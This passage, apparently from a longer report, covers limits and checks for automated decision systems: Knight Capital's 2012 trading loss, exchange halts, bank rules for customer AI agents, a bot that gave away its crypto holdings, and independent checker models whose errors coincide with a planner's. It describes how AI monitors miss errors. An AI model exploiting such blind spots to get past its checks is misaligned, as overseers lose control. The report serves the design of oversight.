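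Senior staff at Knight saw the positions growing when the market opened, but finding the cause took longer. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff also could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the 33 Account collected them from several sources. T in the exposure bound therefore has to run until the system stops, and for Knight most of it was the time people spent working out what was wrong.

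Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading, because the firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Customers' orders still carried the marker, so Power Peg then ran on those servers too, and the losses grew faster. Rolling back is normally a sensible response to a faulty release, but here the older version contained the fault. An automatic cap would have stopped the router without anyone having to understand the cause.

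Knight had also missed earlier chances to find the gap. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly 7.5 million dollars. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether others could send faulty orders. When its compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls, they mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended. If they had asked what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, they would have found that no control would stop it.

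The SEC (2013) announced a 12 million dollar penalty against Knight in its first case under the market access rule, a small sum compared with the trading loss. By the time of the announcement, Knight had merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

### Controls on trading firms and automatic halts

That rule, Rule 15c3-5, had applied since July 2011, a year before the accident, and remains the main American control on firms that send orders directly to exchanges. These firms must have controls designed to block orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold, both for each customer and for the firm as a whole. They must also block apparent duplicates and orders with an implausible price or size. With narrow exceptions, the firm must control these checks, so a customer's trading program cannot switch them off. The firm must review the controls each year, and its chief executive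 must certify that they comply.

The EU's rules are more specific. RTS 6, the technical standard on algorithmic trading that has applied since January 2018, requires price collars, maximum order values and volumes, and a cap on the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange. Firms must immediately count every order they send against their limits, which would have closed the gap in Knight's position limits.

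They must also cap the number of times an algorithm can repeat the same action. When the algorithm reaches the cap, the system switches off until a designated person switches it on again. On average, Power Peg traded about 19,000 times for each customer order, so even a generous cap would have stopped it. The standard also requires a kill function that cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders at once, and real-time alerts within five seconds of the event that causes them.

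Exchanges also set limits. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and for another 15 if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and the index did not fall 13% on any of those days. This is consistent with halts calming the market but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them.

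Since 2013, American exchanges have also kept each stock's price within a band around its average over the previous five minutes. For large companies the band is normally 5% either way. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. EU law requires exchanges to be able to halt or restrict trading after a sharp price movement, but lets them set the thresholds.

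These halts protect the market from a faulty firm, but they would not replace the cap Knight needed to protect itself. They respond to prices, while Knight's trouble was the quantity it bought and sold. In many of the 154 stocks, its trades did not move the price enough to cause a pause, so it would have kept accumulating those shares.

### AI agents with money to spend

AI agents now trade and pay for private individuals, often with much weaker limits than a trading firm's. On 22 February 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde gave its entire holding of a cryptocurrency token to a stranger on X. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) identifies its builder as Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee. According to Boston 25 News, he had given it 50,000 dollars and told it to "make no mistakes".

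*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by Pash (pashpashpash), explains what went wrong. The stranger asked for about 320 dollars' worth of the cryptocurrency solana, supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus. The bot bought around 300 dollars' worth of a token named after itself to send him. It then checked its balance, found 52 million tokens and sent them all. It had owned nearly all of them before the purchase because the token's creator had given it 5% of the supply, but a crash had wiped its memory of the gift. SolanaFloor adds that the bot still had its long-term notes, from which it could reconstruct its habit of giving away tokens but not what it owned.

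Pash puts the loss at roughly 450,000 dollars, the OECD at 441,000, and the bot itself at about 250,000. All three figures are several times what Pash had given the bot. The most an agent can lose is whatever its account holds, though people often assume it is the amount they put in. A wallet-enforced cap of 500 dollars per transfer would have stopped the payment whether or not the bot remembered its balance.

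Several trading platforms that opened to AI agents in 2026 offer limits of this kind. Boston 25 News carried a review of five of them by Finder, a comparison site:

- Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, gives the agent a separate sub-account and lets the customer set its capital, the assets it may trade and the size of each trade.
- Robinhood requires a separately funded account and notifies the customer of each trade. The notification shortens the time to detection but does not cap anything.
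- Public keeps the agent inside one brokerage account, and the customer approves the agent before it starts.
- SoFi's customers set the trading rules in advance and can test them on past data.
- Webull connects the agent directly to the customer's main account, and its disclosures mention no separate one.

On all five platforms, the customer bears the loss if the agent makes a bad trade. American investor insurance covers assets that go missing when a broker fails, not trading losses. The customer's main protection is therefore a separate account that the agent cannot borrow against or refill.

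Bank accounts pose a different problem, because many customers gave their agents their passwords. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* explains that an agent logged in this way looks to the bank like the customer. It has the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate activity record, so the bank cannot limit the agent without also limiting the customer.

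The question became urgent after September 2026, when Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can make bookings and purchases. In October, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab said that they did not allow such agents to log in as customers. Morgan Stanley also blocked them, although it told reporters that it had seen no rogue agents on its systems (Gulf News, *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*). Bank of America restricted them while it worked out who would be liable for their payments. It wants a person to approve any money that leaves an account (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*).

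Wells Fargo changed its contract instead. From 24 November, its terms let customers use agents at their own risk, and the bank treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised. JPMorgan's terms will be much the same from 1 January 2027. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens also made customers responsible for outside agents in November. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) describes the warnings that followed.

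Such terms move the loss to the customer without reducing it. They may not even do that, because federal law limits what consumers pay for unauthorised electronic transfers, and a contract cannot waive that protection. But a transfer generally counts as authorised if the customer gave someone else the means to make it. It is unclear whether this applies to software that misunderstood its instructions, and National Law Review reports that regulators think the law may need clarifying.

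Most of the banks that block agents still let them see balances and spending through approved connections, but not move money. This is the strictest form of scope limit. Schwab plans to offer agents balances and research through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI programs to other systems. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that the protocol does not itself prevent payments, so the protection would come from the permissions that Schwab sets. Read-only access also does not stop an agent from leaking what it reads.

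So far, there is little evidence of harm. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports behind the October restrictions did not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses, and Schwab was blocking only about 10 to 20 attempts a week. But a password gives an agent access to everything the customer has, and Danny Lohrfink, a founder of the financial-planning company Wealth.com, says in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access* that "there's really no undo button on a wire transfer".

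The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while alternatives pay from 3.3% to 5%. A customer with 10,000 dollars in a checking account would earn at least 320 dollars more a year if an agent moved it. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks 47 billion dollars a year. Blocking agents protects customers from rare large losses, but it also leaves many of them earning less interest than they could.

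Giving the agent its own login, with a separate cap from the customer's, would deal with the security problem with fewer drawbacks. The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money* warns that an agent could make thousands of transactions between bedtime and breakfast. A cap of 200 dollars in any 24 hours would limit total spending however many transactions the agent made. Singapore's central bank is planning a "Know Your Agent" protocol for agents that make payments, and Meta says it is developing a way for its agents to identify themselves. Banks could then tell agents from customers, which they must do before they can set separate limits.

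### When a limit blocks the right decision

A cap that limits a faulty planner's spending can also block correct orders. Suppose an epidemic triples the hospitals' needs to 6 million euros a day. The planner responds correctly, but the daily cap blocks half of its orders. If the agency takes two days to raise the cap, the hospitals go without 6 million euros' worth of supplies.

A permanent cap of 6 million would avoid this, but a fault that went unnoticed for four days could then waste 16 million on top of normal spending instead of 4 million. With one such fault every five years, the higher cap would cost up to an extra 2.4 million a year on average. The agency has to weigh that against shortages that might occur once in twenty years and could cause deaths. It does better to keep the cap low and make it quick to raise.

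When orders exceed a cap, the way the system applies it also determines which hospitals go short. If the limit service accepts orders until the total reaches 3 million, the hospitals whose orders arrive first use up the whole amount and the rest get nothing. This rations by order of arrival, which nobody chose, and the agency has reserved rationing decisions for people. The service should hold orders that exceed the cap and release them under the board's shortage rule, with intensive care first.

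People change their behaviour when they see a limit coming. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes when its main index fell by 5% and closed the market for the day when the fall reached 7%. The market closed early on the first day and again three days later, after less than half an hour of trading. Investors who feared being unable to sell had a reason to sell before the index reached the threshold. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening. The two thresholds were close together and Chinese shares often moved by several per cent in a day, so the episode is better evidence against badly set halts than against halts in general. Hospitals that expect the agency to reach its cap by noon would likewise order early and order more than they need.

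Fixed limits, such as 3 million euros a day, are easy to understand and audit, but they become outdated. If prices rise by 4% a year, the agency's normal spending reaches 2.96 million euros a day in ten years, and the cap starts to block ordinary orders. Staff then get used to overriding it.

Adaptive limits change with conditions, as the price bands on American stocks do. They must be based on a measure that the planner cannot influence. Suppose the agency sets each day's cap at one and a half times the average daily spending over the previous 30 days. The cap begins at 3 million, but a faulty planner that spends up to it every day raises the average, and so the cap. After 30 days the cap has reached 6.3 million, though nobody decided to raise it. The agency could instead tie the cap to the number of patients in hospital. If that number rose by 40%, the cap would rise to 4.2 million. A fixed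 ceiling of, say, 5 million would guard against errors in the patient figures.

Emergency limits are higher caps that the agency agrees in advance and a named person can activate. The US government used one in March 2020, when it let federal buyers spend up to 20,000 dollars, instead of 10,000, on a pandemic purchase without the usual competition. In the EU, RTS 6 lets a trading firm submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after risk-management staff have checked it and a designated person has authorised it.

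The agency's emergency cap could allow spending of 8 million euros a day for 72 hours, on protective equipment and essential drugs only. Because it expires automatically, each activation can release at most 24 million euros, even if nobody notices a fault. The head of purchasing should not be able to activate it alone, since the ordinary cap is meant to restrain that department. Renewals need a stricter rule than the first use, because an agency that extends a 72-hour emergency ten times has in effect raised its cap for a month. The board should therefore have to vote on the second extension.

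## Checking the system with an independent model

An order can pass every limit and still be wrong, as when gloves are ordered for a hospital whose storeroom is already full. To catch such errors, the medical-supplies agency needs a second model that independently estimates what the hospital needs. The agency can also measure how often this model misses the planner's mistakes.

### Four jobs for a second model

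A second model can veto the planner's decisions, vote on them, contribute to an average, or take over when the planner fails.

| Job | How it works | Example at the agency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | The second model can block a decision but cannot make one | Hold any order that is more than double its own estimate | It also blocks some correct orders |
| Vote | Three or more models answer the same question, and the majority decides | Match a hospital's request to one of four similar products | The majority can be wrong together |
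| Average | The agency uses the mean of several estimates | Forecast next month's demand for insulin | An error that all the estimates share remains |
| Take over | A simple, well-tested rule replaces the planner when a check fails | Order what each hospital used last week | It costs more, and it depends on the check |

A veto suits purchases and payments that can wait an hour. Its main drawback is false alarms. If the checker wrongly holds 5% of the agency's 400 daily orders, a buyer who takes three minutes over each held order spends an hour a day releasing them. A veto is a poor choice where stopping is itself harmful, as in grid dispatch and benefit payments. Those planners need a fallback rule that takes over when the checker blocks a decision.

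Voting works only when answers can match exactly, such as product codes or yes-or-no decisions on eligibility. Averaging suits quantities, but only if every estimate is roughly right. For example, a hospital might need 100 boxes of gloves, but the planner uses the wrong pack size and proposes 1,000. If the second model estimates 100, averaging produces an order for 550 without alerting anyone that the models disagreed, whereas a veto would hold the order.

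In Simplex, a design that the computer scientist Lui Sha published in 2001, a simple program can take over from a complex one. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The complex program performs well and normally runs the system. A separate check switches to the simple program, which engineers trust, if the complex program's output would break a safety condition. The complex program can then have any number of bugs without making the system unsafe, provided that the check is right and the switch happens in time.

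At the agency, the simple program could order whatever each hospital used in the past week. Suppose this costs 4% more than the planner's choices because it ignores discounts. The agency can afford the extra 80,000 euros a day for a week while engineers repair the planner. It could switch to the simple program when a hospital's stock of essential drugs falls to ten days' supply. If suppliers deliver in four days, the hospital would still have six days' supply when the first delivery arrived. If the agency waited until only three days' supply was left, the hospital would run out before then.

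In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo summarises Sha's main conclusion that a simple and reliable core matters more than the degree of diversity. One reason is that building several versions divides the budget. Suppose a program's error rate is inversely proportional to the money spent on it. If one program with the entire budget would err in 1% of cases, three programs with a third of the budget each would err in 3% of cases each. If their errors were independent, their majority vote would be wrong in only 0.26% of cases. But if the single program would err in 10% of cases, the three would err in 30% each, and their vote would be wrong in 21.6%. Under these assumptions, splitting the budget reduces errors only if the single program would already be fairly reliable.

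### Why errors coincide

Suppose the planner gets 2% of its 400 daily orders wrong, or 8 orders, and the checker misses 10% of wrong orders in general. An average of 0.8 wrong orders a day would then get past the checker, but only if it catches the planner's errors as often as it catches other errors.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee gave the theory of such coincidences in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of multiversion software* (1985). Their insight was that some cases are harder than others for everyone, so even models built separately tend to fail on the same ones. For any order x, let b(x) be the chance that the planner gets it wrong, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses an error in it. Then, in Ghanem's version of their model:

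chance of escape = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if the planner and the checker tend to fail on the same orders. It is zero if how hard an order is for one is unrelated to how hard it is for the other.

For example, suppose 80 of the 400 daily orders have unusual packaging. The planner gets 10% of these wrong and makes no mistakes on the other 320, so it still makes 8 errors a day. The checker misses 40% of errors in orders with unusual packaging and 2.5% of errors in the rest, which averages 10% over all orders. But all 8 of the planner's errors are in orders with unusual packaging, so the checker misses an average of 3.2 a day, or 0.8% of orders. The product of the two average rates is 0.2%, and the covariance adds the other 0.6%, only because unusual packaging is difficult for both models.

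Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that the covariance can also be negative. If the builders deliberately use different methods, the cases that are hard for one model may be easy for the other. Suppose the agency's checker estimates needs from the number of patients and doesn't use packaging data. It might miss 2.5% of errors in the 80 unusual orders but about 12% in the others. Its average miss rate is still about 10%, but 0.2 errors a day escape, a quarter of the number expected if the two models failed independently.

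### Measuring how often two models fail together

The coincident-failure ratio is the rate at which errors actually escape, divided by the rate that independence predicts. A ratio of 1 means that the two models fail independently, and the ratio in the packaging example is 3.2 divided by 0.8, or 4. Ghanem notes that the ratio also equals the checker's miss rate on the planner's own errors, divided by its miss rate on seeded errors, which are errors that someone else has planted. This makes it possible to measure:

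1. An employee who does not know the planner's usual mistakes takes 200 correct past orders and spoils each one, for instance by doubling a quantity or changing a unit.
2. The checker examines these orders. If it misses 20, its miss rate on seeded errors is 10%.
3. Auditors review a random sample of the planner's real orders without seeing the checker's verdicts. To find 50 errors at a rate of 2%, they need about 2,500 orders, or 125 hours of work at three minutes each.
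4. They count how many of the 50 errors the checker had passed. If it passed 20, its miss rate on the planner's errors is 40%, and the ratio is 4.

With samples of this size, the 95% range for the ratio is about 2.3 to 6.8, which is enough to reject independence but not to tell a ratio of 3 from one of 5. The ratio will also come out too high if the seeded errors are too easy to catch, because the checker will miss few of them.

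Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each type of error, because a checker's mistakes may be independent of the planner's on quantities but coincide with them on product codes. The agency should repeat the measurement whenever either model changes. It should also keep the seeded errors secret and replace them regularly, since anyone who knows them can tune a model to pass the test.

With a ratio of 4, the checker is still useful because it catches 4.8 of the planner's 8 daily errors, but it is dangerous to plan as if it caught 7.2.

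Measurement does not work for very rare errors. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. At 400 orders a day, the agency would wait nearly seven years on average for an error that occurs once in a million orders, and it would need dozens of these errors to estimate a ratio. For such errors, the agency has to rely on limits and simple fallback rules, whose behaviour it can work out in advance.

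### The Knight–Leveson experiment and its repeat

In their classic 1986 test of independence, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. They ran every program on a million random inputs. Several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

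In a simplified missile-defence task, each program received a set of radar points, tested 15 geometric conditions, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification and 15 worked examples to five agent systems, which ran 23 language models between them, and asked for a program in each of three languages: Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a screening test of 200 cases, as the students' programs had to. Of the rest, 12 produced no program, 5 crashed and 4 gave wrong answers.

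The 48 programs then ran on a million random inputs. A program failed an input if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a reference program. Twenty-seven of the programs never failed, but the worst failed 10,469 times. If the programs failed independently, each at its own measured rate, we would expect two or more to fail together on about 115 inputs. The researchers found 429 such inputs, 3.7 times as many.

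Using different languages and agents did little to prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Within a single language, shared failures exceeded the expected number by even more. The 13 Pascal programs failed together on 419 inputs, when 2.7 were expected.

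Most of the failures came from one mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. This part of the specification was clear but difficult, and agents from several companies took the same wrong shortcut.

Ambiguity caused other shared failures. For two conditions that involve angles, the specification leaves open whether a program should measure the interior angle or the angle the other way round. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic. But the specification also requires programs to treat two numbers as equal if they are close enough relative to their size, which occasionally makes the two methods give opposite answers. A program could therefore fail despite following a reasonable reading of the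 specification.

An economic mandate can be ambiguous in the same way. A requirement that the agency's planner hold "ten days' stock" could mean ten days at the normal rate of use or at the current rate. During an epidemic that triples use, ten days' stock at the normal rate lasts just over three days. A checker built on the same interpretation as the planner will approve every order. If two teams build their models from the text separately, a disagreement between the models may reveal the ambiguity, which the agency's board can then settle.

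Ron and colleagues also tested majority voting in all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups (11,844) never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

The averages combine two effects. The worst program accounts for more than half of all single-program failures, and without it the average would be about 173. Voting removes its failures almost completely, because the other two programs outvote it. Many groups failed 419 times, however, and none failed more often. If 18 of the 48 programs share one mistake that affects the same 419 inputs, and a group fails on those inputs when it contains at least two of the 18, the average across all groups would be 131 failures. That is almost exactly the average the researchers measured, so one common mistake probably explains nearly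 all the failures that remained after voting.

The study covers one specification and one program for each combination of agent, model and language, so its exact figures may not carry over to other tasks. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is broader, covering 224 programming problems and twelve models. Majority voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have brought (43% for groups of three). The share of the possible gain dropped below 30% when one model wrote all the programs. The choice of models affected the result much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

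### Shared errors among language models

An agency that buys its planner from one AI company might buy its checker from another and assume that the two models are independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested this assumption by having models judge which of two answers was better, when the researchers knew the correct choice.

Three strong models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. But when one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By a standard formula, three such judges provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones.

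On a second dataset, about safety, the ratio was only 2.5, although the correlation was slightly higher at 0.60. The judges erred more often there, on about 29% of pairs. The ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the error rate, so its maximum was about 3.4 on the safety data and about 12 on the first dataset. Ratios are therefore comparable only between checkers with similar error rates, and the agency should always report the miss rates along with the ratio.

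Using models from different companies did not make their errors more independent in this test. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google. The correlation between leading models and small, freely available ones was only 0.07. But small models are less accurate, and on the first dataset a vote that included them was right on 91.5% of pairs, against 93.3% for the three strong models alone. The mixed group did better on the safety data. A weak but different model is more useful with a veto than with a vote, because it can object to an answer without helping to choose one.

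A majority vote among models can be less accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, against 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which one.

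Comparing the text that models write may be a quick way to find promising pairs before testing them fully. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to 100 open-ended prompts. If two models' texts compress much better together than separately, they share patterns. Pairs that shared fewer patterns also tended to share fewer errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. The most different pairs had about half the excess shared failure of the most similar pairs, though the statistical link was fairly weak. The agency could use this method to shortlist checkers, but it would still need to seed errors to choose among them.

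### Averaging forecasts

The agency's planner has to forecast demand before it can order, and averaging several forecasts is an obvious way to improve the result. Suppose n forecasts have the same typical error s, and the errors of any two have correlation r. If none is biased, the typical error of their average is:

s × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

If three forecasts each have an error of 10%, their average has an error of 5.8% when the errors are uncorrelated and 8.6% when they correlate at 0.6. Adding more forecasts with the same correlation hardly helps, because the error can't fall below 10% × √0.6, or 7.7%. Averaging two uncorrelated forecasts gives an error of 7.1%, which is lower than any number of forecasts whose errors correlate at 0.6 can reach.

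A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for language models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up. Errors correlated at 0.59 between different models and at 0.91 between repeated answers from one model. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. If the errors had been unbiased and independent, the reduction would have been at least 74%. When copies of one model revised their answers over three rounds after seeing one another's, their estimates moved much closer together but became barely more accurate. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams made up of copies of one model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

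Most of those models were small. Larger ones did no better in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, while those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three forecasts whose errors correlate at 0.77 would reduce an error of 10% only to 9.2%. GPT-4o is now old, so current models may give a different figure.

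The agency would gain more from one forecast of a different kind. Suppose it keeps two forecasts whose errors correlate at 0.6 and replaces the third with an estimate from the hospitals' lists of booked operations. If that estimate also has an error of 10%, uncorrelated with the other two errors, the error of the average of the three falls from 8.6% to 6.8%.

### Making a checker independent

A less accurate checker can catch more of the planner's errors. Suppose the agency can buy a sophisticated checker that misses 10% of seeded errors, with a coincident-failure ratio of 4, or build a simple one that misses 25%, with a ratio of 1. The sophisticated checker lets through 40% of the planner's errors, or 3.2 a day, and the simple one lets through 25%, or 2 a day. Vendors usually advertise overall accuracy, which would lead the agency to choose the sophisticated checker.

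Builders can make the checker differ from the planner in four ways:

- **Data.** The checker can take pack sizes from suppliers' delivery notes instead of the planner's catalogue, and hospital needs from stock counts instead of past orders.
- **Method.** If the planner uses machine learning, the checker can use arithmetic. A hospital's opening stock plus deliveries minus use should equal its closing stock, and the checker can hold new orders if it does not. Ghanem points out that such checks do not share a language model's blind spots, but they detect only the errors their authors thought of. People can also provide a different method, so long as they form their own view before they see the planner's.
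- **Team.** A separate team may question assumptions that the planner's builders take for granted. Engineering standards for independent verification ask for technical, managerial and financial separation, but Ghanem observes that two teams can satisfy all three conditions and still license the same AI model.
- **Specification.** The checker's builders should work from the purpose of the decision and not from the planner's technical description. A second program that averaged annual income would have confirmed every Robodebt bill. A comparison with fortnightly payslips would have contradicted many of them.

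Using different data and a different specification probably makes the models more independent than using different teams or vendors. The coding experiments support this indirectly, because agents from several companies made the same mistakes when they worked from the same text. No study cited here compares all four on economic decisions, so the agency should measure the ratio after each change it makes.

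Some facts have only one source. If a hospital reports its own stock wrongly, a second model that reads the same report cannot detect the error. The agency would have to send someone to count the boxes in a few storerooms each month and compare the counts with the reports.

### Guidance for American banks

Banks have more experience than most organisations with checking models because they have long used models to price loans and estimate losses. In April 2026 the US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

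The guidance recommends "effective challenge", a critical analysis by objective experts throughout a model's life. They need the knowledge to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. The lawyers who warned about Robodebt had the knowledge to find its faults but lacked the standing to get it changed.

Banks should also assess the risk of their models together. The Federal Reserve says that shared assumptions, data or methods could make several models go wrong at once. A bank whose lending model and loss model both assume that house prices will keep rising could approve each model separately and still lose money on both. To check individual models, the guidance suggests comparing them with other models and with actual outcomes, but only the comparison with outcomes would reveal an error that all the models share.

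A bank that buys a model from a vendor may not receive its code or data, but under the guidance the bank should still validate it. The coincident-failure ratio works here because the bank needs only the answers the vendor's model gives to seeded and real cases.

The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving, but banks should still decide on suitable controls for them. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so it probably would not cover a program like Robodebt's. Even where the guidance applies, banks do not have to follow it. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law.

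The OCC, which regulates national banks, says in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators plan to ask banks and the public about the use of AI, including agents. For now, a bank that uses one language model to check another has no specific federal guidance on how independent the two should be.

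## Simulating a change before it takes effect

Before the medical-supplies agency changes the rule its planner follows, it can run the new rule in a simulation, a program that imitates the hospitals, their suppliers and the deliveries between them. If the agency wants its hospitals to hold 20 days' stock instead of 30, for example, the simulation can estimate what would happen over the coming year. Limits and checking models can't show this because they deal only with the orders the planner proposes today.

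The main methods for simulating a change, from least to most ambitious, are replaying past data, tax-benefit microsimulation, agent-based models and populations of simulated people. The more ambitious methods are meant to capture how people react to the change, but their assumptions are harder to check.

### Replaying past data

In a replay, the agency feeds the planner last year's records and notes what the planner would have done under the new rule. The records cover 146,000 orders, with the delivery dates and each hospital's daily use. The hospitals use 2 million euros' worth of stock a day, so holding ten days' less frees 20 million euros. The slowest delivery in the records took nine days, so a hospital that ordered with 20 days' stock left would still have had 11 days' stock when the goods arrived, and no hospital would have run out.

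Replay takes little effort, and real records contain odd events that nobody would think to invent, such as the early paydays that disrupted Universal Credit. But the records can mislead. For example, if a hospital runs out of a drug, its recorded use falls to zero even though patients still need it. If the agency tries 100 rules on the same year's data and keeps the best, that rule may have done well by luck, so the agency should test it on another year's data.

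Replay's greatest weakness is that it assumes everyone else would have behaved the same way despite the change. Trading firms face this problem when they test a strategy on old prices, which cannot react to the firm's orders. Replaying Knight Capital's faulty orders against the previous day's prices would not have shown that the orders could move some share prices by more than 10%.

### The Lucas critique

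In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a similar objection to the models that governments used to compare policies. Economists estimated from past data how, for example, household spending depended on income. They then changed the tax rate in the model and assumed that the relationship would hold. Lucas argued that such relationships reflect decisions people made under the old policy, and can change when a new policy gives people reason to decide differently. For example, a household may spend most of a tax cut it expects to last but save most of one it expects to end next year.

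The agency's suppliers could react too. To hold a third less stock, hospitals would make each order a third smaller and order 50% more often, which would raise deliveries from 400 to 600 a day. Suppliers might raise their prices to cover the extra trips, or deliver later so they can fill each lorry. Neither reaction would appear in last year's records, because suppliers had no reason for it then.

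Even a small reaction would matter. The 20 million euros is a one-off gain, and if interest, storage and expired goods cost 10% of the stock's value a year, the lasting gain is 2 million a year. A price rise of 0.3% on spending of 730 million would cost 2.19 million, more than the lasting gain. If the slowest delivery took 12 days instead of nine, a hospital would have eight days' stock left when it arrived, below the ten-day level that triggers the agency's alarm.

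One answer is to build what economists call a structural model, which represents the reasons for people's choices. Suppose each delivery costs a supplier 60 euros. The extra 200 deliveries a day would cost 4.38 million euros a year, or 0.6% of the agency's spending. If suppliers passed on the whole cost, the agency would lose about 2.4 million euros a year. The records contain no such price rise, but the agency can predict it because the cost of a delivery does not depend on the agency's stock rule. The prediction still depends on how much of the cost suppliers would pass on. The agency could find this out by trying the rule at a few hospitals, but only after it has ruled out serious harm.

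### Tax-benefit microsimulation

Governments often use microsimulation to compare tax and benefit rules. The program holds data on a sample of households, each representing many similar ones, and calculates what each would pay and receive under the old and new rules. *Enhancing tax-benefit modelling functionality* (van de Ven, Richiardi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the British model UKMOD, calls this direct result the "morning after" effect and distinguishes it from the behavioural effects that follow when people adjust.

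*Modeling Behavioural Response in EUROMOD*, a paper on the EU's counterpart, divides variables into policy variables P, such as tax rates; target variables Y, such as after-tax income; and all others, Z, such as wages and hours worked. A static model calculates Y from P and Z and keeps Z the same when P changes. In this notation, the Lucas critique is that Z may depend on P.

Suppose a parent earns 776 pounds a month, of which the benefit program ignores 292. If the government lowers the deduction rate from 63% to 55%, her award rises by about 39 pounds a month, at the government's expense. A static model estimates only this "morning-after" effect because it assumes that parents don't change how much they earn. But if the lower rate persuades her to earn 200 pounds more a month, that higher award falls by 110 pounds, and the government pays 71 pounds a month less than before the reform. The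 reform would pay for itself if about 35% of such parents did this and the rest changed nothing.

Microsimulation suits questions such as who would gain or lose next month, because the answer is mostly arithmetic. But the data must include whatever the rule depends on. A model that gives every household one wage payment a month will miss the months in which the real program counts two. *Quality assessment of microsimulation models. The case of EUROMOD* presents the model's wide use as indirect evidence of its quality. Having many users helps to find errors in the code, but it does not show whether the forecasts came true.

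### Agent-based models

An agent-based model simulates many people or firms, each following its own rules, and shows their combined effect. Suppose 200 simulated hospitals each use and order ten boxes of gloves a day, and the supplier can deliver 2,200 a day. After one late delivery, half the hospitals double their orders to be safe. Total orders rise to 3,000, leaving the supplier 800 boxes short. If the other hospitals then double their orders too, the shortfall grows to 1,800, although patients still need only 2,000 boxes. Replaying data from a year without late deliveries would not show this surge in orders.

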